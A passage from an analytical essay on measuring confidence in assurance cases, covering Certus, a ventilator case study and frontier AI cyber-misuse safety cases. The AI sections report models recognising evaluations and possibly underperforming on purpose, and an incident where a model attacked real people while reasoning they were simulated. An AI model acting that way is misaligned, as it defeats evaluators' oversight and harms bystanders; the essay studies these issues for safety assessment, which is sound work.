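Hafver and colleagues note that their rule has a probabilistic counterpart, if a probability of 0.5 represents complete ignorance:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

They warn against using it, because probabilities may suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. The formula has a second problem, which some invented figures show. Suppose A has a probability of 0.9, B has a probability of 0.5, and the two are independent. The formula gives 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. The combinations behind it are:

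| Combination | Probability | What follows under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| B true, A true | 0.45 | C |
| B true, A false | 0.05 | Not-C |
| B false | 0.50 | Neither |

C has a support of 0.45 and a non-defeat of 0.95. The formula gives 0.70, halfway between them, because it splits the uncommitted belief evenly, as Smets's betting probability does. An assessor would also get 0.70 if B were certain and A had a probability of 0.7, but then support and non-defeat would both be 0.70. In the first case the developers should investigate the justification, and in the second they probably need a better tool.

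The even split also hides how little a long argument establishes. If the argument has two more steps, each with a justification at 0.5, the formula gives 0.60 after the first and 0.55 after the second, while support falls to 0.23 and then 0.11.

For the crack detector, even the halfway figure is too high. Suppose the justification can fail only because experts find more cracks in person. Then C is false throughout the third row, so support and non-defeat are both 0.45.

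### Doubts that the three values cannot rank

Hafver and colleagues ask whether all uncertainties are equally important. They answer that nobody should accept an argument while any uncertainty remains, so finding one is reason enough for the assessor to refine the argument. This is a reasonable policy for accepting a case, but it is less helpful to a team that has twenty open doubts and only enough money to investigate three.

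The team can rank its doubts without precise probabilities. In the calculation above, confirming the justification would raise the support for C from 0.45 to 0.90, while confirming A would raise it only to 0.50. When A and B are independent, confirming the less probable one always raises the support for C more, so the team only needs to know which one is less probable.

The three values also don't show how small doubts accumulate. If a claim needs a hundred subclaims and each one meets the criteria for strong knowledge, the claim counts as true even if at least one subclaim is probably wrong, as with Pollock's hundred measurements.

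The method can also err in the other direction, by marking a claim as uncertain when the evidence has established it. Suppose the developers know that the tool works on both wet and dry concrete, but not whether a particular wall is wet. "The wall is wet and the tool works on wet concrete" is then uncertain, as is "the wall is dry and the tool works on dry concrete". Under the usual three-valued rule for "or", joining these two statements gives another uncertain statement, even though the tool works on the wall either way. The degree of support would be 1, because every combination of assumptions establishes the claim.

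Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real case.

### Practitioners' views of numbers

Diemert interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and had an average of 16 years in assurance. They came from fields such as cars, aviation, defence and rail. All 19 had used some form of peer review to gain confidence in a case, 12 had used defeaters and 9 had used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system, and both had also used qualitative methods.

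Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods. One said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Another considered an 86 percent confidence that a system would not harm anyone, and expected trouble defending it to a regulator. However, none of the 13 had reported using a quantitative method on a real system. Of the two people who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear.

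Diemert also asked what stops people from assessing confidence by any method, qualitative ones included:

| Barrier | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|
| More work | 13 |
| Inadequate guidance | 12 |
| Difficulty interpreting the results | 10 |
| Subjectivity | 9 |
| Doubt about whether the assessment itself is trustworthy | 9 |
| Immature methods | 8 |

Sixteen participants thought assessing confidence should be mandatory or at least recommended. Nobody could say when to stop looking for defeaters.

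Diemert recruited the participants through professional contacts, so the counts do not show how common these views are among practitioners in general. They do suggest that a new method has to be quick to apply and produce results that are easy to explain.

### Possibility, necessity and nine levels of belief

In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) proposed a small programming language to address such complaints. An assessor describes belief in words such as "high" and writes a rule that anyone can read for each step. The first version used a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 meant no confidence that the claim was true, so an untested claim and a refuted one could both score 0.

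Diemert's dissertation replaces that scale with one based on possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh proposed and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed. The possibility of a claim is the degree to which the evidence leaves it open, and its necessity is the degree to which the evidence requires it:

necessity(C) = 1 − possibility(not-C)

Necessity and possibility are related in the same way as support and non-defeat, but they combine differently. The possibility of "C or D" is the larger of the two possibilities, and the necessity of "C and D" is the smaller of the two necessities, with no adding or multiplying. (Haenni and colleagues use "possibility" for a quantity that they calculate from probabilities.)

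In Certus, at least one of a claim and its negation must be fully possible. A claim's necessity can therefore rise above 0 only when its possibility is 1, so the allowed pairs of necessity and possibility form a single path from impossible (0, 0), through complete uncertainty (0, 1), to certain (1, 1). Diemert relabels this path as a scale from −1 to +1. A positive value x means a necessity of x and a possibility of 1. A negative value x should mean a necessity of 0 and a possibility of 1 + x, but the dissertation gives the possibility as −x, which would make an almost rejected claim almost fully possible.

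The single scale cannot represent conflicting evidence. An untested claim and the earlier claim with two conflicting tests both have an obvious value of 0, although the second had a support of 0.45. Possibility theory can represent a conflict by making both outcomes less than fully possible, but Certus excludes that and so loses much of the advantage of having two measures.

Each verbal level is a fuzzy set, which means a value can belong to it partly. Values from 0.5 to 0.8 belong fully to "high", and membership falls to zero at 0.4 and 0.9. A value of 0.55 belongs fully to "high" and half to "low".

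| Level | Values fully in the set | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 4 |
| Very high | 0.8 to 1 | 3 |
| High | 0.5 to 0.8 | 2 |
| Low | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 |
| Uncertain | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 |
| Skeptical | −0.5 to −0.2 | −1 |
| Opposed | −0.8 to −0.5 | −2 |
| Very opposed | −1 to −0.8 | −3 |
| Rejected | −1 | −4 |

A fixed scale reduces the risk that two readers will understand "high" differently. But 0.6 on that scale is not a probability, so nobody can check it against how often claims with "high" belief turn out to be true.

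### Rules for subclaims and defeaters

An assessor can write a rule for a particular step. In one example, an inspection of source code supports a claim about a car's cruise control, and the rule limits belief in the claim to "low" because inspection alone cannot prove that software is correct. The assessor can also use one of three built-in rules. MIN takes the lowest belief among the subclaims, MAX takes the highest, and FUSE averages their ranks and rounds towards zero.

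Each built-in rule has three versions, one for each interpretation of defeaters. The next table shows the FUSE versions applied to a claim with one defeater and one subclaim that is believed to a very high degree.

| Belief in the defeater | Eliminative | Deductive | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Opposed | High | Very high | Rejected |
| Low | Low | High | Rejected |
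| Certain | Uncertain | Skeptical | Rejected |

The deductive version subtracts the defeater's rank from the subclaim's and ignores any defeater the assessor rates uncertain or lower. None of the three versions has a separate rule for undercutting defeaters, so the assessor has to write one.

FUSE also does arithmetic on ranks. Graydon's objection to counting doubts applies here, because nothing shows that the step from "low" to "high" equals the step from "very high" to "certain". In the deductive version, averaging can even give a high rank to a claim with a fatal defeater. Two certain subclaims and one certain defeater give (4 + 4 − 4) / 2 = 2, which is "high". Four certain subclaims and the same defeater give "very high". MIN gives "uncertain" in both cases and is the safer choice.

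### Tests of the built-in rules

Diemert's sensitivity analysis tested all nine built-in rules against eight requirements. For example, adding a credible defeater should lower belief in the claim, and resolving one should never lower it. Every rule met the requirements within the limits of its definition (MIN, for instance, responds only to the weakest subclaim). The analysis covered single steps and tested only whether belief moves in the right direction. The diluted defeater passes because it lowers belief from "certain" to "high", though few regulators would accept that result.

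The propagation analysis compared Certus's rules with two numerical methods on arguments up to five levels deep, giving every piece of evidence the same belief. When each piece had a belief of 0.9 and every subclaim was necessary, a Bayesian network gave the top claim a belief of 0.90 at one level and 0.59 at five. When each piece had a belief of 0.5 and any one subclaim was sufficient, the result rose from 0.50 to 0.97. The Dempster-Shafer method of Idmessaoud and colleagues gave the same figures when every subclaim had full weight. In Certus, "very high" belief in the evidence gave "very high" belief in the top claim at every depth, which Diemert considers an advantage.

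The result follows from the definitions, because the minimum, maximum and average of identical values are all that value. It does not show that Certus is right, since 0.59 is the correct probability if the five pieces of evidence are independent and the claim depends on all of them.

A better argument for stability is that the number of subclaims is often arbitrary. If an analyst splits one hazard into four smaller ones, the system is no more dangerous, but four subclaims at 0.9 have a product of 0.66. The assessor should raise each to about 0.974 to keep the total at 0.9, but may well forget to. Certus avoids that mistake, but it shares the defect of Pollock's weakest-link rule when the number of possible failures actually increases.

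### The ventilator

The gVent is a low-cost ventilator that uses gravity to pressurise the air. A group at the University of British Columbia designed it during the COVID-19 pandemic, built a prototype, and stopped work in 2022. Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, later published an assurance case of 445 nodes for the ventilator's control software. Diemert, who works for the company but did not write the case, applied Certus to about 155 of those nodes, which make up the argument that the software will not let too much pressure build up where the air reaches the patient.

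He required "high" belief in the top claim before deployment, a lower bar than usual because the device was for emergencies. The real argument did not justify that level of belief, so he imagined further evidence, including unit tests, bench tests and a code inspection, which raised belief in the top claim to "high". The field data, also imaginary, are for 100 ventilators, each in use half the time, with a report every 45 days.

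Three indicators connect the field data to the argument. One counts memory errors, with a warning above one per million hours of use and a danger level above one per 100,000 hours. The events run as follows:

| Event | Belief in the top claim |
|---|---|
| Before the first deployment | High |
| One memory error in 108,000 hours | Skeptical |
| Software repaired, system tests not repeated | Rejected |
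| Software repaired, code inspection not repeated | Uncertain |
| All evidence renewed, second deployment | High |
| One over-voltage event in 108,000 hours | Skeptical |

The case study shows that the effects of one change in the field can spread up through the argument and cross a threshold the developers set in advance. The work was also quick, taking about four hours for 144 decisions, but that excludes the time needed to examine real evidence. Diemert made every judgement himself, so the study does not show whether two assessors would agree.

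The first row has a more serious problem. Before deployment there are no field data, but the rule counts this as an error rate of zero and sets the doubt about running out of memory to "very opposed". It therefore treats missing evidence as strong evidence that the defeater is wrong. If the doubt were "uncertain" instead, the rules would make the claim about safe memory storage uncertain as well, and the ventilator would probably have missed its threshold. Even 54,000 hours without an error would be weak evidence, because if the true rate were one per 100,000 hours, the chance of seeing no error would still be 58 percent.

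The third row has the opposite problem. Nobody has repeated the system tests, so belief in the top claim falls to "rejected", as if somebody had shown that the ventilator was dangerous. On the two-number scale, a missing test report would lower the claim's support and leave its non-defeat unchanged. Both problems come from the rules for this case. Certus would let the assessor write "uncertain" in both places, but the vocabulary alone does not keep missing evidence separate from contrary evidence.

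The memory warning's threshold is also misleading, because it looks like a failure rate but a single error is enough to trigger the warning for the first two years. At 1,200 hours of use a day, the ventilators need more than two years to accumulate a million hours. Stating the result in words does not remove false precision if the rules behind the result contain figures like this one.

When the warning comes, the imagined developers advise hospitals to stop using the ventilator or to restart it every 24 hours. A hospital with no other ventilators has to compare the risk of a memory error with the risk of leaving a patient without a ventilator. To do that, it needs an estimate of the error rate, which it can't get from the word "skeptical". A rate of one error in 108,000 hours implies about a one in 450 chance of a memory error for a patient who spends ten days on the device, not counting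 any benefit from restarting. An estimate from a single error could be wrong by a factor of five or more, so the developers should give the hospital a range.

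## A cyber-misuse safety case for a frontier AI model

The ventilator's developers could at least count errors per hour of use. A company about to release a new AI model has no comparable record when it argues that nobody will use the model for a serious cyberattack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, published in February 2025 by a group at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, applies Assurance 2.0 to that argument. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.)

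### A claim that the model lacks the ability

The group starts from a template by Goemans and colleagues for an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm. A control argument accepts that the model could cause it and relies on safeguards, while a trustworthiness argument relies on the model's own good behaviour. The template begins with these claims:

| Claim | Statement |
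|---|---|
| C1.1, the top claim | Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. |
| C2.1 | Even without safeguards, the system would not make attackers more capable of conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting. |
| C2.2 | The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. |

Developers can support C2.1 by testing the model. They can't test it for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the case for C2.2 relies on monitoring for new attacks after release. The details of this part are hypothetical. Monitoring detects any new type of attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the developer takes the model offline within one more day. The total is seven days if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. The case also claims that a novel attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days, because no past attack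 did more in the seven days after its detection.

The group doesn't present this as a strong argument, and it attaches two defeaters. Novel attacks have sometimes gone undetected for weeks, and executives may ignore the shutdown protocol to keep the model online. There is also a gap between the argument's two halves, because the seven-day limit includes the time needed to detect an attack, but the damage record starts only at detection and so leaves out early damage. Switching off the model also may not stop an attack already under way.

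The developers could accept a remaining doubt about C2.2 as a residual risk only if they estimated the harm from attacks they cannot describe. The group expects this problem to recur with frontier models and suggests relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it.

### Probabilities from fifty copies of one model

The Delphi method collects forecasts from experts in rounds. After each round, the experts see a summary of everyone's answers and can revise their own. The group had no human experts available, so it used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after the fifth round. In the final estimate, the group gave more weight to instances whose answers had varied less between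 rounds.

To check the method, the group ran it on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, since a forecaster who gives every event the average rate is perfectly calibrated. The questions were also about general events, not weaknesses in safety cases.

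The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to prove right:

| Defeater | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cyber risks may grow faster than monitoring can follow | 71% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Evaluators may bias the tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
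| Developers have limited sight of later enhancements to the model | 62% |
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% |

Over ten runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was between 4 and 7 percentage points. The group values this consistency, but it shows only that the method gives similar estimates each time. Fifty instances of one model learned from the same data, so they probably share the same errors, much like several metrics calculated on one dataset. Some of the defeaters are also too vague to have a clear probability. For example, "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is true even if only one serious attack stays undisclosed in a decade.

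The estimates can still give the argument's non-defeat, which is the probability that none of its eight defeaters holds. This is about one in 3,700 if the defeaters are independent and 27 percent if they overlap as much as possible. The non-defeat of the top claim could still be 1, because none of the eight would by itself show that the model is dangerous. The group expects developers to deal with most of these defeaters before release, so the figures describe an unfinished case.

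### The difficulty of reaching 0.95

The group used invented probabilities, not the panel's, to calculate confidence in the seven-day limit. The limit needs seven things to be true: the three steps work as planned, the evidence for each step is representative or otherwise sound, and no delay occurs between steps. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives:

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.17

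The sum of doubts gives 0. To reach 0.95 by either rule, each of the seven parts would need a probability of about 0.993. In a case with seventy parts, each would need about 0.9993. The group doubts that anyone could justify probabilities this high for judgements about the future, such as whether executives would switch off a valuable product within a day.

Even 0.95 may be too low, because it leaves a one in twenty chance that the argument fails. The group thinks a high-risk system could require a far higher level. Standards for aircraft software and car electronics set how much assurance work a given risk requires, but the group found no equivalent for frontier AI. If a regulator required 0.999 for the seven-part argument, each part would need about 0.9999.

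The result could improve if some parts backed each other up. The group suggests that monitoring could draw on dark-web chat groups and on reports from companies' security teams. If each source had a 0.6 probability of detecting an attack in time, and the two were independent, the probability that at least one would do so is 0.84. The overall figure would rise only from 0.17 to 0.24, and it wouldn't rise at all if both sources missed the same attacks.

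Developers also have to choose which doubt to investigate first. The group scores each doubt by adding the probability that it is right to the confidence gained if it is wrong, then dividing by the effort needed to investigate it. The doubt about detection scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38, and the doubt about the shutdown scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The gains in confidence hardly affect these scores, which would be 1.25 and 0.81 if both gains were zero, so a doubt about something trivial could come first. The group notes that the gains are small and recommends testing different weights.

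### The probability in the claim and confidence in the argument

A safety claim can itself contain a probability, for example "the chance of a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion of damage is no more than 1 percent". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* relates this probability to confidence in the argument:

P(deployed system is safe) = f(probability of safety stated in the claim, confidence in the argument)

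The group doesn't specify the function f. Multiplication is an obvious candidate. Suppose the claim gives a 0.99 probability of safety and the assessor has 0.8 confidence in the argument for it:

| Case | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The argument holds and the system is safe | 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 | Safe |
| The argument holds and the system is unsafe | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 | Unsafe |
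| The argument fails | 0.2 | Neither |

The product, 0.792, is the degree of support for safety, and the non-defeat is 1 − 0.008 = 0.992. An executive who took 0.792 for the probability of safety would think the chance of serious harm was 0.208, which is 26 times what the argument supports. If the system has a 0.9 probability of being safe when the argument fails, the ordinary probability of safety is 0.792 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.972. (If the claim says "at least 0.99", then 0.792 and 0.992 are both minimums.)

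The group explains confidence by comparing it to that of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times out of 20. The comparison is helpful but hides the difference between support and probability. The remaining 5 percent counts against the forecaster's claim because the day isn't sunny when the forecast is wrong, whereas a wrong safety argument leaves open whether its conclusion is true.

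The group also describes a choice between a very strong claim, such as "no cyber risk at all", and a weaker claim made with more confidence. In this example, the stronger claim would need a confidence of 0.792 to support safety as much as the weaker one does. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put the probability inside the claim, so that developers have to argue for it directly.

### What a low test score establishes

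One measured claim in the template is that the model did not score above the level of a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" on a set of tasks. To infer C2.1 from this score, the developers must assume that the tasks cover the skills an attacker needs and that their elicitation was good enough. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and computing time to bring out everything a model can do.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrate how elicitation can miss some of what a model can do. Shah (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI measured its trend in cyber ability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. AISI said this limit understated what the models could do, and in other experiments it allowed up to 100 million. A month after Claude Mythos Preview launched, a newer version completed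 a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A low score may therefore be weak evidence of what the same model could do with a higher token limit, or of what its next version could do.

The next table shows the effect on C2.1 of adding doubts one at a time, then a contrary test. The probabilities are invented and independent.

| Evidence and doubts | Support for C2.1 | Non-defeat of C2.1 |
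|---|---|---|
| Low score, no doubts | 1 | 1 |
| Tasks cover the necessary skills with a probability of 0.8 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Elicitation was good enough with a probability of 0.7 | 0.56 | 1 |
| The model recognised the test and held back with a probability of 0.25 | 0.42 | 1 |
| A later test, sound with a probability of 0.9, shows that the model helps attackers | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The first three doubts are undercutting defeaters, and only the last row contains evidence of danger. In this calculation, the "elicitation" row covers what the testers did and the next row covers what the model did, so that the model's holding back is not counted twice.

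### A model that recognises a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so the figure doesn't directly apply to tests of cyber skill. A model may also recognise a test and behave as it always does, so the figure isn't the probability that a good result is worthless. If a model recognised 96 percent of its tests and held back in a tenth of those, the chance that it held back in any one test would be about 0.10.

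Little is known about how often models deliberately underperform. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarises a December 2025 report in which AISI found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. That finding is a year old, and a model that was good at underperforming would leave little evidence of it.

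Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which involves reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even where they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

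cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in size or direction. Anthropic did report that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, a reviewer with access to the model's internal states linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. Without knowing the direction, an assessor should count recognition as an undercutting defeater of the favourable result.

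A model that recognises a test of ability can hide a skill but cannot display one it lacks, so its recognition casts no doubt on an unfavourably high score unless it cheated. Bad behaviour is harder to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in AISI's cyber evaluation. In replications, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

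This affects which operation an assessor should use. Suppose tests give the opinion (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) that a model behaves safely, and there is a 0.25 probability that the tests are invalid because the model recognised them. Trust discounting gives (0.45, 0.15, 0.40), which also weakens the evidence of bad behaviour. The skeptical challenger gives (0.45, 0.20, 0.35) and leaves that evidence unchanged, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend. OpenAI's result is a reason to discount the evidence of both safe and bad behaviour when estimating how often a model will misbehave in use. For a decision about release, the skeptical challenger seems safer.

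### Inability arguments in late 2026

In early 2025 the Arcadia group thought an inability argument might be enough for the models of the time, but expected developers to need control and trustworthiness arguments as models improved. Anthropic's leading models reached that stage in a little over a year. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed one of AISI's two simulated attacks in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. Later that year, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

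C2.1 is the claim that a model would not help attackers even without safeguards. There is now strong evidence against it for Anthropic's leading models, such as the last row of the table of test results. Better elicitation or more representative tasks would only strengthen that evidence. The evidence is probably similar for OpenAI's leading models, because GPT-5.5 also exceeded AISI's trend in May. An inability argument may still work for a weaker model, but developers don't necessarily rely on one. For example, Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, but Anthropic still gives it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

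Inability arguments play a smaller part in the safety case for Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber task, the system passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Anthropic can argue that the classifiers catch dangerous requests and that Opus 4.8 can do little with them. If those two claims were independent and had supports of 0.9 and 0.8, the combined argument would have a support of 0.72.

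### Risk levels in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades its main claims with words such as "unlikely" and "low". Its argument about misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, consists of eight numbered claims. One is that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, which is still a kind of inability claim. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

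Combining evidence is still a problem when confidence is expressed in words. Claim 3 says it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and is unknown to Anthropic. Of the four subclaims, two say this is "unlikely" and two say it is "somewhat unlikely", based on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training actually used and an alignment assessment. Suppose "unlikely" means 0.2 and "somewhat unlikely" means 0.35. If the four are independent reasons for the same conclusion, the doubt falls to about 0.005, which is certainly "very unlikely", but if they overlap completely, it stays at 0.2. Some overlap is likely, because Anthropic's good experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment both depend partly on its ability to detect misalignment.

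A one-word risk rating can also be easy to misread. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in the summary of Mythos 5's system card from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. In August, it raised the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. Someone who had read only the uncorrected summary, which already said "low", could easily have missed the increase.

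Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts the rating of "low" for Mythos 5.2 but describes Anthropic's judgements near its risk thresholds as "vibes". For biological risk, he asks what test result would have crossed the threshold. Stating that result in advance would make a verbal level much easier to check, without requiring a probability for the whole argument.

The Arcadia group recommends that people outside the company look for defeaters, because developers have a motive to find their own system safe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is such a review, written for METR, which evaluates AI models. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. Reviewers who have only a report can find faults in its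 reasoning, but they can't repeat a test or look for results it omits.

### The BIG argument

An inability argument is about a model, but the harm depends on the whole system in which people use it. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a safety case for that system in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Their "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) approach covers both narrow AI and frontier models. It keeps established principles of safety engineering, such as attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk. The argument addresses the social setting as well as the technology, according to the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* (2025).

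Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity, so C2.1 is either true of both or false of both. Any difference in their risk comes from the safeguards and from who can use each version. The Arcadia group's example already considers some factors outside the model, since its case for C2.2 depends on monitoring staff and on executives' willingness to shut the model down.

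A whole-system case can still gain support from safeguards when the inability argument fails. Suppose either inability or the safeguards would be enough to establish the top claim, and the safeguards alone would establish it with a probability of 0.7. With the earlier support of 0.42 for inability, support for the top claim is 0.83. After the test shows that the model can help attackers, support for inability falls to 0.07, but support for the top claim is still 0.72.

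But a safety case for the whole system also depends on more claims, such as the claim that nobody steals the model and runs it without its safeguards. Five such claims, each with an independent support of 0.95, would lower the 0.72 to 0.56. A developer who left them out would report the higher figure for the same system, so a regulator needs to check what each case covers before comparing the figures.

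## Examples in which confidence calculations mislead

Before comparing confidence figures from different safety cases, a regulator needs to know whether it can trust the methods that produced them. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined this question for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and published a journal version in 2017. They found twelve proposed techniques in fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative such as subjective logic, and one used weighted averages.

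For each of the twelve proposals, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the proposers' own example and then changed it to see whether the result stayed plausible. They kept the original formulas and weights where they could, to avoid the objection that they had misused the method. Nine proposals gave implausible results. The other three could not be tested this way, because two had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one.

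Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody can justify relying on these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy without strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. They do not claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. They also accept that a method with a few bad cases may still be right most of the time, but showing this would take experiments or historical data.

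### One bad hazard among twenty-one

One of the nine is a Dempster-Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues. The top claim in their example is that the developers have dealt adequately with every hazard, and the method averages the opinions about the individual hazards. Graydon and Holloway extend the example to 21 hazards. Twenty of them each have a formal proof, with the opinion (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), and the last has a fault analysis and tests that together give (0.815, 0.111, 0.074).

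The example has two versions, each with a different problem in the case. In one, somebody entered the premises of a proof incorrectly, so the proof for hazard 20 is worthless. In the other, operating history shows that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the claim allows.

| Version | Support for the top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence good | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
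| Proof for hazard 20 worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Operating history contradicts the claim about hazard 21 | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

The support barely changes because, in an average of 21 hazards, no single hazard can change the result by more than 1/21, or about 0.05. But the top claim is about every hazard, and a claim that needs all its parts can't have more support than its weakest part, which has a support of 0.05 when the proof is worthless.

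A worthless proof is an undercutting defeater, but Graydon and Holloway assigned it a disbelief of 0.90. They acknowledge that an uncertainty of 0.90 might have been more appropriate. This change would raise the top claim's non-defeat from 0.861 to 0.902 and leave its support at 0.765, so the average hides the problem either way.

They also merge hazards 1 to 19 into one, which changes nothing about the system, and report that support falls from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure is wrong because they divided the sum for the three remaining hazards by 21 instead of 3. The correct figure is 0.555, so the result still depends on how an analyst counts hazards, but less than they claim.

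### A hazard list that nobody trusts

Another counterexample is a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues, which models the argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. The argument is weak if the list of hazards is incomplete. When Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list's completeness from 85 percent to 99.9 percent, confidence that the system is safe rose from 89.5 percent to 90.0 percent. When they lowered confidence in completeness to 0.1 percent, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 percent.

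The cause is a single table in the network, which gives the premises at least a 0.8 probability of being adequate even when the list is incomplete. The network also gives a 0.9 probability that A and B have been eliminated, so confidence in safety cannot fall below 0.72, however poor the hazard analysis is. Zhao and colleagues called the table "very arbitrary".

Other methods seem too pessimistic. Graydon and Holloway applied a method by Cyra and Górski to a system with twenty hazards. An assessor was sure that four of the hazards were under control, had very high confidence about thirteen and had high confidence about three. The method returned "very low confidence" in the system's safety. It returned the same result when there was almost no support for the claim that one hazard was under control and the assessor was certain about the other nineteen.

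Whether this is an error depends on what probabilities the words stand for. If "very high" means 0.8 and "high" means 0.6, and the hazards are independent, the probability that all twenty are under control is about 0.01. If the words mean 0.99 and 0.95, it is 0.75.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that these counterexamples do not affect their 2025 rules for Assurance 2.0. They rerun the one about the hazard list by treating the list's completeness as a side claim and multiplying:

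| Confidence that the list is complete | Zhao and colleagues' network | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

(Bloomfield and Rushby print 0.009 percent in the last case because they used 0.01 percent for the list.) The figures in the last column are much better if readers take them as degrees of support. An incomplete list doesn't make a system dangerous, so 0.09 percent is not the probability that the system is safe.

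They concede that their rules are not particularly sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, but they defend the rules by pointing out that the logic check comes first. A subclaim with a support of 0.05 would not count as true in that check, so the assessment would stop.

That works for a subclaim that reviewers already know to be bad, but they don't need a calculation to find it. It helps less with a subclaim they narrowly accept. Suppose twenty subclaims have a confidence of 0.95 and one has 0.70. The average is 0.938, compared with 0.950 if all 21 were equally strong. The difference is so small that an assessor would have to look at the subclaims one by one to find the weak one, although Bloomfield and Rushby say that the probabilities will reveal such subclaims. Under the older product rule, the result would fall from 0.34 to 0.25.

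Even when the logic is checked first, answering much of the objection therefore depends on human judgement. That may be appropriate, but it makes the method only as good as the reviewers, and the reply includes no data on how often reviewers catch a proof with the wrong premises.

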